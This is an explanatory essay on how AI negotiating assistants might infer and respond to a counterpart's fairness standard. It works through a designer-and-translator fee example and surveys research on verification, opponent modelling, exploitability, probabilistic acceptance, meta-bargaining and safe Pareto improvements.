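- Evidence is missing. The buyer's agent cannot tell whether the price of 80 came from the promised rule or from an attempt to charge as much as possible.

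Verification can supply missing evidence and sometimes bring estimates together, but it cannot remove a conflict between rules. It must also address the point in dispute. A mechanic's report on the bicycle's new gears might raise the buyer's estimate to 100, and the sale would then go through at 80. Proof that the seller's software had applied its 20 percent rule would show that the seller was not cheating, but the buyer's limit would still be 72. Xie calls the first kind of proof *signal attestation* and the second *execution attestation*.

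Suppose the translator's assistant says equal gains justifies its demand for 500 because another client has offered 200. Proof that its software applies equal gains would establish which standard it is using, but not whether the other client really offered 200.

Execution attestation lets an AI negotiator prove which rule it followed, which a person cannot do, but this only partly solves the problem of spotting opportunists. The translator could choose whichever rule pays best in each negotiation and prove each time that the assistant had followed it. The designer's assistant would need proof that the same rule applied across several deals, including some where it cost the translator money.

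Being able to verify conduct could make both sides less defensive. In one of Xie's examples, when the seller cannot prove restraint, it prices freely, and the buyer tells its agent to insist on 25 percent of the estimated value. When the seller can prove restraint, it adopts a restrained rule, and the buyer requires only 5 percent. Xie chose the numbers to show that this can happen, and the paper has no data on how often it would. In a small pilot, *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) added a simple automatic check to negotiations between agents. The clearest benefit was more consistent results, and average efficiency improved less than expected.

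### Software that learns from behaviour

In automated negotiation research, *opponent modelling* means estimating the other side's preferences and strategy. One approach fits a curve to the counterpart's successive offers. In the classical version that Shah and colleagues describe, a single number determines whether concessions come early or late. Extending the curve gives a guess at where the counterpart will stop, but doesn't explain why. A counterpart whose demands level off at 500 might believe in equal shares, be bluffing, or have an offer from another client.

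In *Cooperation without exploitation between self-interested agents*, Damer and Gini estimated how much an opponent cares about the agent's payoff, which is closer to a moral attitude. Their agent assumes that its opponent maximises its own payoff plus A times the agent's payoff. An opponent with A = 1 cares equally about both payoffs, one with A = 0 is indifferent to the agent's, and one with A = −1 is spiteful. The two play a series of different games, each with 16 possible actions, and both see all the payoffs.

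The agent starts with 400 guesses about the opponent's attitude, the attitude the opponent expects from the agent, and how the opponent chooses between stable outcomes. After each move, the agent gives more weight to the guesses that predicted the move well. When a few guesses have most of the weight, it draws a new set near them. This technique, called a *particle filter*, is a practical way to apply Bayes' rule when there are too many possibilities to list.

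The agent needed only a small number of games to make useful predictions, and it earned more than it would have without learning, even when the opponent's attitude drifted. But it could learn nothing when the opponent's attitude had more than a 5 percent chance of being redrawn at random before each game, which might correspond to a company that keeps changing its negotiator during a negotiation.

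The attitude A measures how much someone cares about the other party, not what they consider fair. Two translators could care equally about the designer and still disagree about whether hours should count. The method also needs visible payoffs and repeated choices among many actions, but a negotiation over one brochure may produce only three or four offers.

### Learning a group's values from its play

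*Inverse reinforcement learning* can estimate more than one number. It starts from observed actions and searches for the rewards that would make them sensible, whereas in ordinary reinforcement learning a program receives rewards and learns how to act.

Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Culturally-attuned AI*, applied it to a cooking game with 300 Americans, 190 of whom identified as White and 110 as Latino. Each participant controlled a chef who delivered soup alongside a second chef. A computer secretly controlled the second chef, who had to walk much further for onions. Participants could pass onions to the second chef, but this took time and so lost them points. In the first round, Latino participants shared 0.24 onions per soup on average and White participants 0.14.

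The researchers then estimated a set of rewards for each group. Leaving an onion for the other chef had a higher value in the rewards learned from Latino participants. Agents trained on those rewards favoured sharing more than agents trained on the rewards from White participants, in the original kitchen and in six new layouts. In a different task, where an agent could keep money or donate it to a poorer agent, the agent trained on Latino participants donated more often.

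That last result is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers told the program that onions and money were both "resources", and no people played the donation game, so nobody knows whether the two groups would donate differently. Participants also earned no money for their scores, so being generous cost them no money. The rewards describe how much a group helped but not the principle behind it, since a player might pass an onion out of concern for equality, need or effort.

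Learning one person's values this way would be harder, because a counterpart in a negotiation supplies far less data than the researchers had. They pooled 2,958 short sequences of play, about ten per participant, to estimate the average for each group.

The counterpart's behaviour also depends on how the assistant treats it. In the second round, some participants played the disadvantaged chef and received help from the computer. They then shared roughly twice as much in the third round as in the first, while those who received no help hardly changed how much they shared. A generous reply from the translator might therefore reflect the assistant's last concession rather than what the translator thought fair at the start.

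### Language models as judges of the other side

Unlike these numerical methods, a language model can take account of the reasons a counterpart gives. But models often fail to work out what the other side wants. In *Mind or Message?* (2026), pairs of model agents negotiated 160 times over several issues, including one on which both sides wanted the same thing. They reached agreement 96.2 percent of the time but missed the shared preference in 76.6 percent of the deals. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* cites a review of 32 studies which found that people make this mistake in about one agreement in five, though on different tasks. Model agents that disclosed their interests honestly lost almost as much joint value as those that disclosed them strategically, so deception was not the main cause of their mistakes.

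Models seem better at recognising an untrustworthy party than at using that knowledge. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) studied repeated negotiations in which one member of the group was an adversary. In one setting, agents based on a Grok model identified the adversary in at least 91 percent of their assessments. Across the models and settings, the groups still failed to agree 47 to 64.5 percent of the time, although each negotiation contained a deal that suited every honest party and could pass without the adversary's vote. Giving the Grok agents guidance on how to use their assessments raised their agreement rate by 16.5 to 30.5 percentage points.

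A sensible design might therefore have the language model estimate how likely each message is under each standard, while ordinary software keeps the running probabilities and uses them to choose the next offer. The Bayesian agents that outperformed GPT-4o at trading chips worked from a similar running list. However, none of these experiments tested a model on identifying a fairness standard, so we don't know how accurate its estimates would be.

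### Nationality, language and names

An assistant might also notice that the translator writes in a particular language or has a name common in one country. Since fairness standards vary between societies, this is statistical evidence of which standard the translator holds, but it is very weak.

Knowing a participant's group helps little in predicting how much they shared in the cooking game. An earlier version of the paper, *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines* (2023), reports a difference of 0.4 standard deviations between Latino and White participants. If sharing followed a bell curve in each group, about 58 percent of Latino participants and 42 percent of White participants would be above the midpoint between the two averages. Knowing someone's group would then change the odds that they were above the midpoint by a factor of about 1.4. Gender, age, race and political orientation together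 explained only 8 percent of the variation in sharing.

By comparison, the translator's demand for 500 was six times as likely from someone who believes in equal shares as from someone who believes in shares by contribution. If the assistant considers only these two kinds of translator and starts with odds of 2:1 for equal shares, evidence from group membership that favours equal shares by a factor of 1.4 raises the probability that the translator holds that standard from about 67% to 74%.

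| What the assistant has observed | Ignoring the group | Using the group |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 67% | 74% |
| The demand for 500 | 92% | 94% |
| A second, equally informative choice | 99% | 99% |

After a single counteroffer, the counterpart's group makes a difference of about two points. The second choice has to come from a new situation, because repeating the same demand adds almost nothing. Language and names are even weaker evidence than the group, because they only hint at it. They can also distort the assistant's own behaviour, as when models offered less in Punjabi despite learning nothing about the counterpart.

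Group averages are most harmful when the assistant uses them to judge honesty. The translator's demand did not change the assistant's initial estimate of the ratio of sincere parties to opportunists. If the assistant had started by assuming that people from the translator's country were often opportunists, its conclusion would have kept that prejudice in full. Such assumptions can be badly wrong, as the German men's low expectations of Egyptian men were.

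Prejudice can also create evidence that seems to confirm it. Autor's notes describe an experiment by Kassin, Goldstein and Savitsky (2003) in which interrogators questioned people about a mock theft. Some interrogators had heard that 80 percent of suspects were guilty, and others that 20 percent were. Listeners to the recordings judged 40 percent of suspects guilty when the interrogator had expected guilt, and 30 percent otherwise. They also found the suspects in the first group more defensive. The difference in guilty verdicts could be chance, but an assistant that expects a hard bargainer may open harshly, meet resistance and treat that resistance as proof that it was right.

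Stereotyping can wrong someone even when the stereotype is accurate on average. A translator who gets a lower offer because others from the same country tend to accept less is losing money over other people's habits or poverty. The translator probably cannot see the reason, and so cannot dispute it. If many users rely on the same assistant, the translator will get the same treatment repeatedly.

Oliveira and colleagues warn that systems which learn from a group can pick up its prejudices, and that someone could use an agent to win a person's trust by imitating their culture. It is safer for the assistant to use background knowledge to decide what to ask than to estimate numbers directly. If it knows that lead contractors in some places customarily take two thirds, it can ask whether the translator follows that custom, then base its estimate on the answer and what the translator does next.

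## Adjusting to another standard without rewarding inflated claims

Once the assistant has estimated the translator's standard, it has to decide how far to adjust to it. Suppose the designer thinks shares should match contributions, so the assistant proposes 600 for the designer and 400 for the translator, but the translator will not sign for less than 500. If the assistant never adjusts, it loses the deal and the whole surplus of 700, even if the translator is sincere. If it always adjusts, the designer gets 500 today, but translators who hear about it will learn to claim whichever standard pays them most, such as market price, which would give them 520.

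The assistant can hardly tell sincere translators from opportunists by a single demand, so it can't reliably adjust only to the sincere ones. It needs a response that saves some deals with sincere translators but leaves an opportunist no better off for demanding 500.

### Welfare functions

Stastny and colleagues studied this dilemma in a game where two players each choose B or S. If both choose B, the first player gets 4 and the second gets 1. If both choose S, each gets 2. If their choices differ, neither gets anything.

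A *welfare function* turns the two players' payoffs into a single score, and the best outcome is the one with the highest score. In this game, the best outcome is different under each of three common welfare functions. The last column shows what happens if the players toss a coin and both follow the result, which gives them average payoffs of 3 and 1.5.

| Welfare function | How it scores an outcome | Both choose B | Both choose S | A coin decides |
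|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Sum of the payoffs | **5** | 4 | 4.5 |
| Egalitarian | Smaller payoff | 1 | **2** | 1.5 |
| Nash | Product of the payoffs | 4 | 4 | **4.5** |

All three are impartial, since swapping the players' names would not change any score.

Welfare functions cover only some fairness standards. They depend on what each party ends up with but not on how the money came about, so none of these three can express shares based on contribution.

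### Policies that can follow more than one norm

Stastny and colleagues define a *norm* more broadly, as compliant behaviour, a test for whether the other player has deviated, and a punishment to use after a deviation. If the players repeat the game, one possible norm is that both always choose B. If one switches to S, the other keeps choosing B, and both get nothing until the first switches back.

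A *norm-adaptive policy* is a strategy that can follow at least two norms and picks one based on the observations so far. An assistant would have such a policy if it started with shares by contribution, then switched to equal shares after seeing the translator apply that rule consistently.

To test the idea, Stastny and colleagues adapted an algorithm by Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017) that resembles tit-for-tat. The original version learns one way of playing that maximises the players' total payoff and another that punishes the other player. During the game, it compares the other player's moves with the cooperative ones. When it detects cheating, it punishes for a while and then cooperates again. Stastny and colleagues first changed the algorithm so that it could maximise any single welfare function instead of the total payoff, but the agent still could not switch from one welfare function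 to another.

Their norm-adaptive version has a set of welfare functions and starts with one. If the other player's moves fit a different function in the set, the agent picks again. It punishes only moves that look like cheating. The order matters, because an agent that checks for cheating first may punish someone for being fair in a different way.

### What happened when separately trained agents met

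The researchers used two games with one obvious way to cooperate, a repeated prisoner's dilemma and a game about collecting coins on a grid. They also used two games in which players could cooperate in several ways that favoured different sides, the repeated B-or-S game and a modified coin game.

In the modified coin game, two coins appear at a time, one shared and one private. The players can collect the shared coin only by stepping on it together, and this gives one player more than the other. Only the player whose colour matches the private coin can collect it. The total payoff is highest if the players always take the shared coin. A welfare function that also penalises inequality would let the player who gains less from the shared coins occasionally take a private one.

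Agents trained separately usually cooperated in the first pair of games. In the second pair, their results were slightly worse if they had trained on the same welfare function and much worse if they had trained on different ones. Using another training method, which has no explicit welfare function, did not prevent the problem. Agents trained that way settled on B in some training runs of the B-or-S game and on S in others, then failed when the researchers paired agents from different runs.

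The next table shows how well separately trained agents did when paired in the modified coin game, a setup called *cross-play*. A score of 1 means they did as well as possible by at least one of the two welfare functions, and 0 means cooperation failed completely.

| First player's standard | Second player: total payoff | Second player: penalise inequality | Second player: either |
|---|---|---|---|
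| Total payoff | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Penalise inequality | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Different standards badly lowered the score when the first player cared only about the total and the second also cared about inequality, but did no harm when the standards were swapped. A likely reason is that, with the standards swapped, each agent's standard favoured the other player, so neither asked for more than the other would give. In the original arrangement, making one agent flexible raised the score from 0.12 to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which agent was flexible.

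### Why flexibility invites exploitation

These scores measure whether the agents cooperated, not who gained from it. When a flexible agent meets an inflexible one, they end up following the inflexible agent's standard. If the designer's assistant accepts either 600 or 500 for the designer, and the translator's assistant accepts only 500 each, the designer gets 500. The translator then has a reason to make the assistant inflexible, even if the translator would have been happy with 400. *Exploitability* is how much a counterpart can gain from an agent by asserting a standard it does not hold, and here it is 100.

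Stastny and colleagues show that a better algorithm could not fully remove this trade-off. Suppose the first player in the B-or-S game insists on the utilitarian outcome and the second insists on the egalitarian one, and that each standard is stable, meaning that nobody can gain by departing from it alone. The first player can then get at most 2, because a higher payoff would mean that it gained by departing from the egalitarian standard. Likewise, the second player can get at most 1. Any strategy that does better than this against another standard gives up stability, so some counterpart can exploit it.

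In the brochure negotiation, the corresponding limits are 500 for the designer and 400 for the translator. Each gets what the other's standard would give them, and 100 goes to nobody. Inflexible agents can easily do much worse, because if each treats the other's standard as cheating, they may punish each other indefinitely.

### Accepting an unfair deal only if both sides lose

In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, the AI safety researcher Yudkowsky (2013) had earlier proposed a rule for getting some of the benefit of a deal without rewarding inflated claims. His example is a four-round prisoner's dilemma in which the players can make binding agreements. If both always cooperate, they get 12 each. If both always defect, they get 8 each. If one always cooperates and the other defects once, the cooperator gets 9 and the defector gets 14.

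Someone who thinks 12 each is fair should refuse 9 for themselves and 14 for the other player, even though 9 is better than 8. If other players know this person would accept 9, they will never offer 12. Suppose the other player sincerely believes that 11 and 13 is fair. Yudkowsky would refuse that too, and accept 10 and 11 instead. Both players do better than 8, but asserting a different standard leaves the other player with 11 rather than the 12 they could have had by agreeing to equal payoffs.

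The rule is that a negotiator accepts a deal it considers unfair only if the other side gets less from it than from the deal the negotiator considers fair. Each side can prepare a list of deals that starts with the one it considers fair and gets steadily worse for both, such as payoffs of 100 and 100, then 98 and 99, then 96 and 98. The two sides settle where the lists meet.

Suppose the designer's assistant will accept less than 600 for the designer, but takes 5 off the translator's 400 for every 30 the designer gives up. It would accept 570 for the designer and 395 for the translator, for example. The translator's assistant starts from 500 each and takes 5 off the designer's share for every 30 the translator gives up. The best deal they can agree on gives the designer 480 and the translator 380, and leaves 140 unspent.

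People rarely throw away part of a fee, but they can reduce a deal's value in other ways, such as agreeing on a smaller job. Yudkowsky warns that a smaller deal penalises the other side only if they cannot make up the loss elsewhere. Selling a buyer half as many goods at an unfairly low price does not penalise them if a shop next door will sell them the other half on the same terms.

### Giving each side what the other considers fair

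In a comment on Yudkowsky's post, Stuart Armstrong suggested dropping the penalty and giving each side what the other considers fair for it. The designer would get 500, the translator would get 400, and 100 would be lost, which is the limit that Stastny and colleagues later derived. Neither side can gain by inflating its claim, because the claim determines only what the other side gets.

Another commenter objected that this also removes any reason to treat the other side well. The translator could declare that the designer deserves only 300 and still get 400. A spiteful translator might do this on purpose, and an indifferent one might do it carelessly or as a threat. With the penalty of 5 for every 30, the same declaration would lower the translator's share from 380 to 340. Even a tiny penalty gives the translator a reason to be fair, though a larger one wastes more money when both sides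 are sincere.

*Cooperative Oracles* (2017) turns the idea into a formal procedure for any number of players. Each player has a *fair set*, which contains every outcome in which that player does not feel exploited. The procedure finds the outcomes that are in every fair set and picks one that no player can improve on without making another worse off. Roughly, the procedure always finds an outcome if each player has a response to whatever the others do that leaves them feeling unexploited, and if that response does not jump when the others change their behaviour slightly.

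Small disagreements about fairness can quickly leave both sides worse off. In one example, two players in a prisoner's dilemma would get 1 each by cooperating fully, but each thinks it should get 1.1 and the other 0.8. If a player gets less than 1.1, it reduces the other's 0.8 by a tenth of the shortfall. Both end up with about 0.77, so each would have done better by accepting the other's proposal.

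### Accepting the demand some of the time

An assistant can impose a similar loss without spoiling the deal by accepting an unfair offer only some of the time. Samin (2024), in *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, explains a version that Yudkowsky first described in a serialised novel. In an ultimatum game over $10, a responder who thinks $5 each is fair accepts an offer of $4 with a probability just under five sixths. The proposer keeps $6 if the responder accepts, so offering $4 earns the proposer slightly less than $5 on average, which is less than they would get by offering $5.

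Suppose the translator insists on 500. The translator's outside option is 100, so accepting 400 would mean a gain of 300 and getting 500 would mean a gain of 400. The assistant must accept with a probability *p* for which

p × 400 < 300, so p < 0.75.

If the assistant accepts with probability 0.7, insisting is worth an average of 280 to the translator, less than the 300 from agreeing to 400. The designer, whose outside option is 200, gains 300 if the assistant accepts and nothing if it refuses, so insisting is worth an average of 210 to the designer.

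| How the assistant responds when the translator insists on 500 | Designer's average gain | Translator's average gain | Average loss of surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always refuses | 0 | 0 | 700 |
| Always accepts | 300 | 400 | 0 |
| Accepts with probability 0.7 | 210 | 280 | 210 |
| Settles for 480 and 380 | 280 | 280 | 140 |
| Gives each side what the other considers fair | 300 | 300 | 100 |

The two compromises in the bottom rows waste less than the lottery, but they require the translator to agree to a deal that visibly discards money. The assistant can carry out the lottery alone, without the translator's agreement.

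Compared with always accepting, the lottery costs the designer 90 on average whenever a translator insists, and gains the designer 100 whenever a translator who would have demanded 500 takes 400 instead. The designer breaks even if about 47 percent of such translators back down. After the single demand for 500, the assistant had put the chance that the translator was not a sincere equal-sharer at about 43 percent. Even if all of those translators backed down, the designer would average about 291, slightly less than the 300 from always accepting. But a policy of always accepting attracts more opportunists, so the 43 percent would rise.

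A commenter on Samin's post suggested accepting with a probability equal to the share of the money on offer. That also makes an even split the proposer's best choice, but it rejects low offers much more often. The responder would accept 4 dollars out of 10 only 40 percent of the time, compared with about 83 percent under the other rule. An offer of 1 dollar would be accepted 10 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent under the other rule.

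### A second offer after a refusal

The calculation for the brochure assumes that a refusal ends the negotiation. If the translator can come back and accept 400 after losing the lottery, insisting on 500 is worth 370 on average (0.7 × 400 + 0.3 × 300), compared with 300 from accepting 400 at once, so the lottery no longer protects against inflated claims. Several commenters on Samin's post pointed out versions of this problem.

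One answer is for the assistant to refuse every early offer, keep bargaining until the other side stops improving its offer, and use the lottery only on the final one. If it lost the lottery, it would have to walk away for good, even if the other side then made a better offer for an honest reason. For example, the translator might have lost another client overnight and now be glad to take 400. The assistant often cannot tell such a change from a tactic, and none of the commenters found a rule that would let it reopen negotiations for honest reasons without rewarding tactics.

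*Probabilistic Negotiation* describes a manager at a financial technology company who tried a public lottery at work. Before a performance review, the manager told a superior that the chance of staying was 100 percent after the highest rating, 90 percent after an average one, 70 percent after a below-average one and 50 percent after a formal warning. The rating was average, and the manager rolled a die and stayed. The employer took it well, perhaps because the manager's team analysed risk for a living. One reader warned that elsewhere the same approach could permanently damage trust. The case shows that the method can seem less strange to someone used to thinking in probabilities, but a single case with an average rating does not show that the announcement influenced the employer's decision.

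### What these rules take for granted

The 0.75 limit depends on the translator's outside option. If the translator has another offer worth 200, agreeing to 400 gains them 200 and getting 500 gains them 300, so the limit falls to two thirds. If the assistant still accepted 500 with probability 0.7, insisting on it would gain the translator 210 on average, more than the 200 from agreeing to 400. Samin advises refusing outright when the other side's payoffs are completely unknown, and otherwise accepting with a probability low enough to be safe. If the outside option could be anything up to 200, that probability is below two thirds.

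Uncertainty about outside options also limits any other procedure. *Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information* (van Damme and Lang, 2022) considers two parties who know that a deal is better than no deal for both of them, but not how much better it is for the other side. The paper proves that when the parties are dividing something like money, and every combination of outside options is possible, a procedure that always ends in a deal cannot make either party's expected payoff depend on their outside option.

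The brochure example shows why. Under equal gains, a translator with an outside option of 100 gets 450, and one with an outside option of 200 gets 500. If the assistant always believed the translator, every translator would claim 200. A translator whose outside option is 100 gains 350 by telling the truth and 400 by lying, so to make lying unprofitable, the assistant would have to accept claims of 200 less than seven eighths of the time. Some translators who really have another offer would then lose the deal, so an assistant that wants to respect outside options it cannot check must let some good deals fail.

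The lottery only requires the assistant to compare what two deals are worth to the same translator, not to compare the two parties' payoffs. If the translator is short of money, so that satisfaction grows with the square root of the gain, the limit on the acceptance probability rises from 0.75 to about 0.87, and accepting with probability 0.7 is harsher than necessary. Comparing one person's satisfaction with another's matters mainly in choosing the fair deal to start from. Yudkowsky doesn't specify how to choose that deal and assumes that each side has an answer.

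The policy also works only if the translator believes the assistant will follow it. Once the translator has insisted on 500, accepting brings the designer 300 and refusing brings nothing, so the assistant is always tempted to skip the lottery and accept. A translator who expects this will ignore the threat of refusal. The assistant could publish an encrypted record of its random number before the negotiation and reveal the number afterwards, which would prove that it had not chosen the result. The translator would still need evidence that the assistant acts on the result.

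However, the translator's assistant could also credibly commit to 500 before learning anything about the designer's policy, and leave the designer's assistant to roll its die. Samin argues that this does not matter because an agent can ignore the order of commitments and respond only to the offer. A commenter replied that the translator's side can reason the same way, so it is unclear why one side's firmness should win. If both commit early and each expects the other to yield, they get no deal.

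The user must also be prepared to lose some deals. At 0.7, the designer has a 30 percent chance of ending up with 200 instead of 500, which may be unacceptable to someone with rent to pay. Deciding whether to take that risk involves both strategy and the user's authority over concessions.

### One policy in millions of negotiations

A designer who negotiates alone has little reason to take that risk. The next translator will probably never hear about the refusal, so the designer gives up 90 on average and deters almost nobody. A reputation for firmness develops only if people can connect one negotiation with the next.

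They can do this easily with an assistant that millions of people use, because its copies behave alike. Araujo and Uhlig found that each language model's choices in the ultimatum game were predictable from the size of the sum and whether the opponent was a person or an AI. Once translators know that the assistant always accepts 500, even those who consider 400 fair would give up 100 by asking for only 400.

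A firm policy also works better when it is predictable, because a lottery deters only people who know about it. If 70 percent of the translators who would otherwise demand 500 backed down once they knew the policy, designers would gain 343 on average, compared with 300 from always accepting. But the benefit goes mainly to designers who never have to use the lottery, while a few lose their whole deal. A designer facing a sincere translator would do better with an assistant that made an exception, but if it made exceptions for everyone who asked, the policy would no longer deter inflated claims.

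### Adding something both sides value

The two sides can sometimes avoid the clash by trading across issues. Suppose the designer values having their name first on the brochure at 130, and the translator would lose only 20 by giving up that spot. The designer could take the first credit and 480 in money, and the translator could take 520. By their own valuations, the designer then has 610 and the translator 500, so each reaches the figure they consider fair.

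This also makes an inflated claim less harmful, because the translator has to give something up to get the extra money. But a translator who believes in equal shares of everything may also want half the value of the credit, and the claims would again exceed the total. Each side also has a motive to exaggerate how much it is giving up. The assistant should still look for such trades before it resorts to a lottery, because nobody loses money when a trade succeeds.

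The designer and the translator could also use shares by contribution for this brochure and equal shares for the next, or toss a coin to choose the rule for both. With a coin toss, the designer would get 550 on average and the translator 450, which happens to give them equal gains. But if opportunists knew that the assistant always offered a coin toss, they would name a standard more favourable to themselves.

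### Agreeing on a procedure

People who cannot agree on what is fair may still agree on a procedure for settling their dispute. *A meta-allocation mechanism in cooperative bargaining* (Anbarci and Yi, 1992) analyses one for two sides that propose different standards. The procedure improves what they would get without a full agreement, step by step, until nothing is left to divide.

In the brochure case, both proposals give the designer at least 500 and the translator at least 400, so the two sides could settle those amounts first. They would then apply their rules to the remaining 100. Both rules give the designer at least 50 of it and the translator at least 40, which leaves 10 in dispute. Repeating these steps would give the designer about 556 and the translator about 444. A mediator could run this process without judging either standard, but would have to watch for inflated claims. If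 the translator argued for a 70 percent share instead of half, the same steps would give the translator about 571.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's post suggested another use for a third party. The designer and the translator would each get only what the other considers fair, and the third party would keep the leftover 100. Nothing would go to waste, and neither side would profit from a dispute. But the third party must not secretly return money to either side, or that side would have a reason to disagree.

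Economists have also studied bargaining over the standard itself. In *The Nash bargaining solution is optimal* (van Damme, 1986), each side names a rule for dividing the gains. If the rules conflict, the parties exclude any deal that gives a side more than its own rule would. They then apply both rules to the remaining deals, and repeat this until they agree.

In the earlier case, the client caps the designer's share at 600. The designer names Nash's solution, which gives the designer 550, and the translator names the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, which gives the designer about 455. They then exclude deals that give the designer more than 550 or the translator more than about 545. Nash's solution still gives the designer 550. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule now gives the designer 508, then 530 and 540 in the next two rounds, moving toward 550, so the translator gains nothing by naming it. Among the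 rules that meet van Damme's conditions about risk aversion, only Nash's solution is always a stable choice for both sides. Trockel (2002), in *A universal meta bargaining implementation of the Nash solution*, obtains a similar result with a different procedure that allows every rule and any number of players.

This result depends on the procedure, so it isn't a neutral argument for Nash's solution. *Mechanisms supporting the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution* (2003) reports that Youngsub Chun changed the procedure so that the rival rule wins. *A non-cooperative approach to meta-bargaining theory* presents a further change that favours the egalitarian solution. In *Revising Claims and Resisting Ultimatums in Bargaining Problems*, Spinnewijn and Spinnewyn (2014) describe a procedure that leads to Nash's solution if the parties cannot revise their claims and to Kalai and Smorodinsky's if they can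 always revise them. Someone who knows these results could win the argument about fairness by choosing the procedure.

These models also assume that people name a standard because of what it earns them. That fits an opportunist, but a translator who sincerely believes in equal shares would not switch to Nash's solution just because it performs better. An agreed procedure can help such a person only if they consider the procedure itself fair or would rather accept its result than lose the deal.

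### Making disagreement less costly

When the parties cannot agree on a standard or a procedure, they may still be able to reduce the damage. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) sets out a plan for research on safe Pareto improvements by the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that works on preventing conflict between powerful AI systems. A *safe Pareto improvement*, an idea introduced by Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer, is a change in how agents bargain that leaves all of them better off, whatever strategies they started with. The agents do not have to agree on what is fair, because each can keep making the same demands as before.

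One example is a *simulated conflict*. Two sides that might otherwise go to war agree to bargain as they would have anyway, but to accept the result of a simulated war if the talks fail. Another is a *surrogate goal*. Suppose an agent's owner worries that others will threaten to damage something valuable to get concessions. The owner makes the agent care slightly more about something worthless, such as keeping a particular file. Others can now put just as much pressure on the agent by threatening the file, and nobody loses anything important if they carry out the threat.

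For the brochure, the two assistants could agree before bargaining that the joint job will go ahead even if they fail to settle. Each side would then get at least what it would have got by conceding completely, which is 500 for the designer and 400 for the translator. If they worked separately, they would get only 200 and 100. DiGiovanni reports that he and colleagues (2024) found conditions under which agents would each choose such a guarantee.

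But a guarantee can encourage higher demands. If the translator demanded 800, a complete concession would leave the designer with 200, while the translator would still be sure of 400. The designer should therefore accept the arrangement only if it does not lead the translator to demand more. DiGiovanni considers two definitions of this condition. The stricter one, *foreknowledge independence*, requires an agent to make the same demand it would have made had it known the other side would reject the arrangement. *Participation independence* only requires that the demand not depend on whether the other side actually accepts the arrangement.

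An agent can pass the second test and fail the first. It might demand 60 percent whether or not the other side accepts, but have chosen 60 only because it expected acceptance. Otherwise, it would have demanded 50. Researchers have not settled which test a counterpart should insist on. Both are hard to check because they depend on what an agent would have done in a situation that never arose. Even proof of which rule the agent followed would not be enough, because its owner may have chosen the rule with the arrangement in mind.

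The parties could also disagree about which arrangement to use. One arrangement might give the designer 550 if talks fail and another 500, so the original dispute would return in a new form. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies improvements based on commitments that others can verify afterward, and finds that in some settings even determining whether an improvement exists is computationally hard.

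Ordinary assistants are not ready to use these methods unaided. DiGiovanni wrote in April 2026 that the models he and his colleagues had tried were mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even with plenty of explanation. A company could still build a simple version into its assistant, such as a promise to finish a joint job on terms set in advance if talks about the fee fail. Both users would have to accept those terms before either assistant made a demand.

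## What the assistant owes its user and the other party

A designer who believes in shares by contribution gives up 100 to satisfy someone else's idea of fairness if the assistant agrees to 500 each with a translator who believes in equal shares. Adjusting can also cost the counterpart money. Suppose another translator has always worked for lead contractors who keep four fifths of the fee. This translator considers 200 normal, and it is more than the 100 available without a deal. If the assistant adjusts to what this translator expects, the designer gets 800 and the translator gets 200, although all three standards in the running example would give the translator at least 400.

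An assistant that always adjusts would therefore pay a demanding translator 500 and a modest one 200 for the same 20 hours of work. Whether that is acceptable depends on whose standard should govern the deal.

### Loyalty, fair dealing and a public standard

An assistant could act purely as the designer's loyal agent. It would predict the translator's fairness standard, just as it would predict the translator's outside option, and use that prediction to get as much as possible for the designer. The money it would otherwise concede belongs to the designer, who never authorised a gift. The translator can refuse, find other work or use an assistant too. Offering more than the translator asks for could be condescending, because it implies that the translator's view of lead contractors is mistaken. It might also backfire, since players in some societies turned down very generous offers.

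These arguments are most convincing when both sides bargain equally well, and often they don't. OpenAI's o3 took 88 percent of the surplus when it sold to Gemini 2.5 Flash. A translator with a weak assistant may end up with 200 even if they don't believe in any fairness standard that would justify it.

Under *fair dealing*, the assistant still works for the designer, but it owes the translator honesty and may not profit from the translator's ignorance or desperation. Alvin Rubin, an American federal judge, made a similar proposal in 1975 that lawyers should negotiate in good faith and refuse a result that was unconscionably unfair to the other side. The American Bar Association included a duty to be fair to other negotiators in a 1980 draft of its professional rules, but dropped it from the version it adopted in 1983. A lawyer with that duty would have to judge the client's deal while arguing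 for it, and clients might prefer a lawyer without such scruples.

Dealing fairly may only slightly worsen users' results in some markets. For *Project Swap* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had agents trade books on behalf of its staff. Colliander (2026), in *AI ska förhandla din lön*, reports that half of the agents were told to be ruthless, while the other half also had to help everyone get a book they liked. The ruthless agents did better by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. But people with different tastes can all gain from a good swap, whereas every extra unit the translator gets from a fixed fee comes from the designer.

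The assistant could instead apply one *public standard*, such as equal gains, to everyone. Nobody could then profit by claiming a convenient standard, though the translator could still lie about an outside option. The assistant would also propose the same division whichever side it represented. But someone has to choose the standard, and surveys in Norway and the United States found no majority for any one view of fairness. If the designer and the translator both accept the custom that the lead contractor takes two thirds, an assistant that insists on equal gains would overrule them.

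A public standard would also give whoever writes it a lot of power. *AI agents are deciding who captures the value* (Manchon, 2026) describes the US Justice Department's case against RealPage, a company whose software was used by landlords to set rents. The department treated RealPage as a party to coordination among the landlords. The proposed settlement restricts RealPage's use of competitors' private data. A fairness rule would not need such data, but a company whose assistant decided how the value was split in millions of deals would still have to answer for the result.

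The table shows what each approach would pay the two translators.

| Approach | Translator who insists on 500 | Translator who expects 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Loyal agent | Up to 500, if the designer prefers that to losing the deal | 200 |
| Fair dealing | Up to 500, on the same condition | 200 or more, depending on what the translator wants after hearing the facts |
| Public standard of equal gains | 450 or no deal | 450 |

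### Why someone might accept very little

Taking the modest translator's low figure could be respectful or exploitative, depending on why the translator named it. The translator may sincerely think that lead contractors deserve four fifths because they find the clients and take the blame when a job goes wrong. If the translator would still think so after learning everything the assistant knows, paying 200 respects a considered view.

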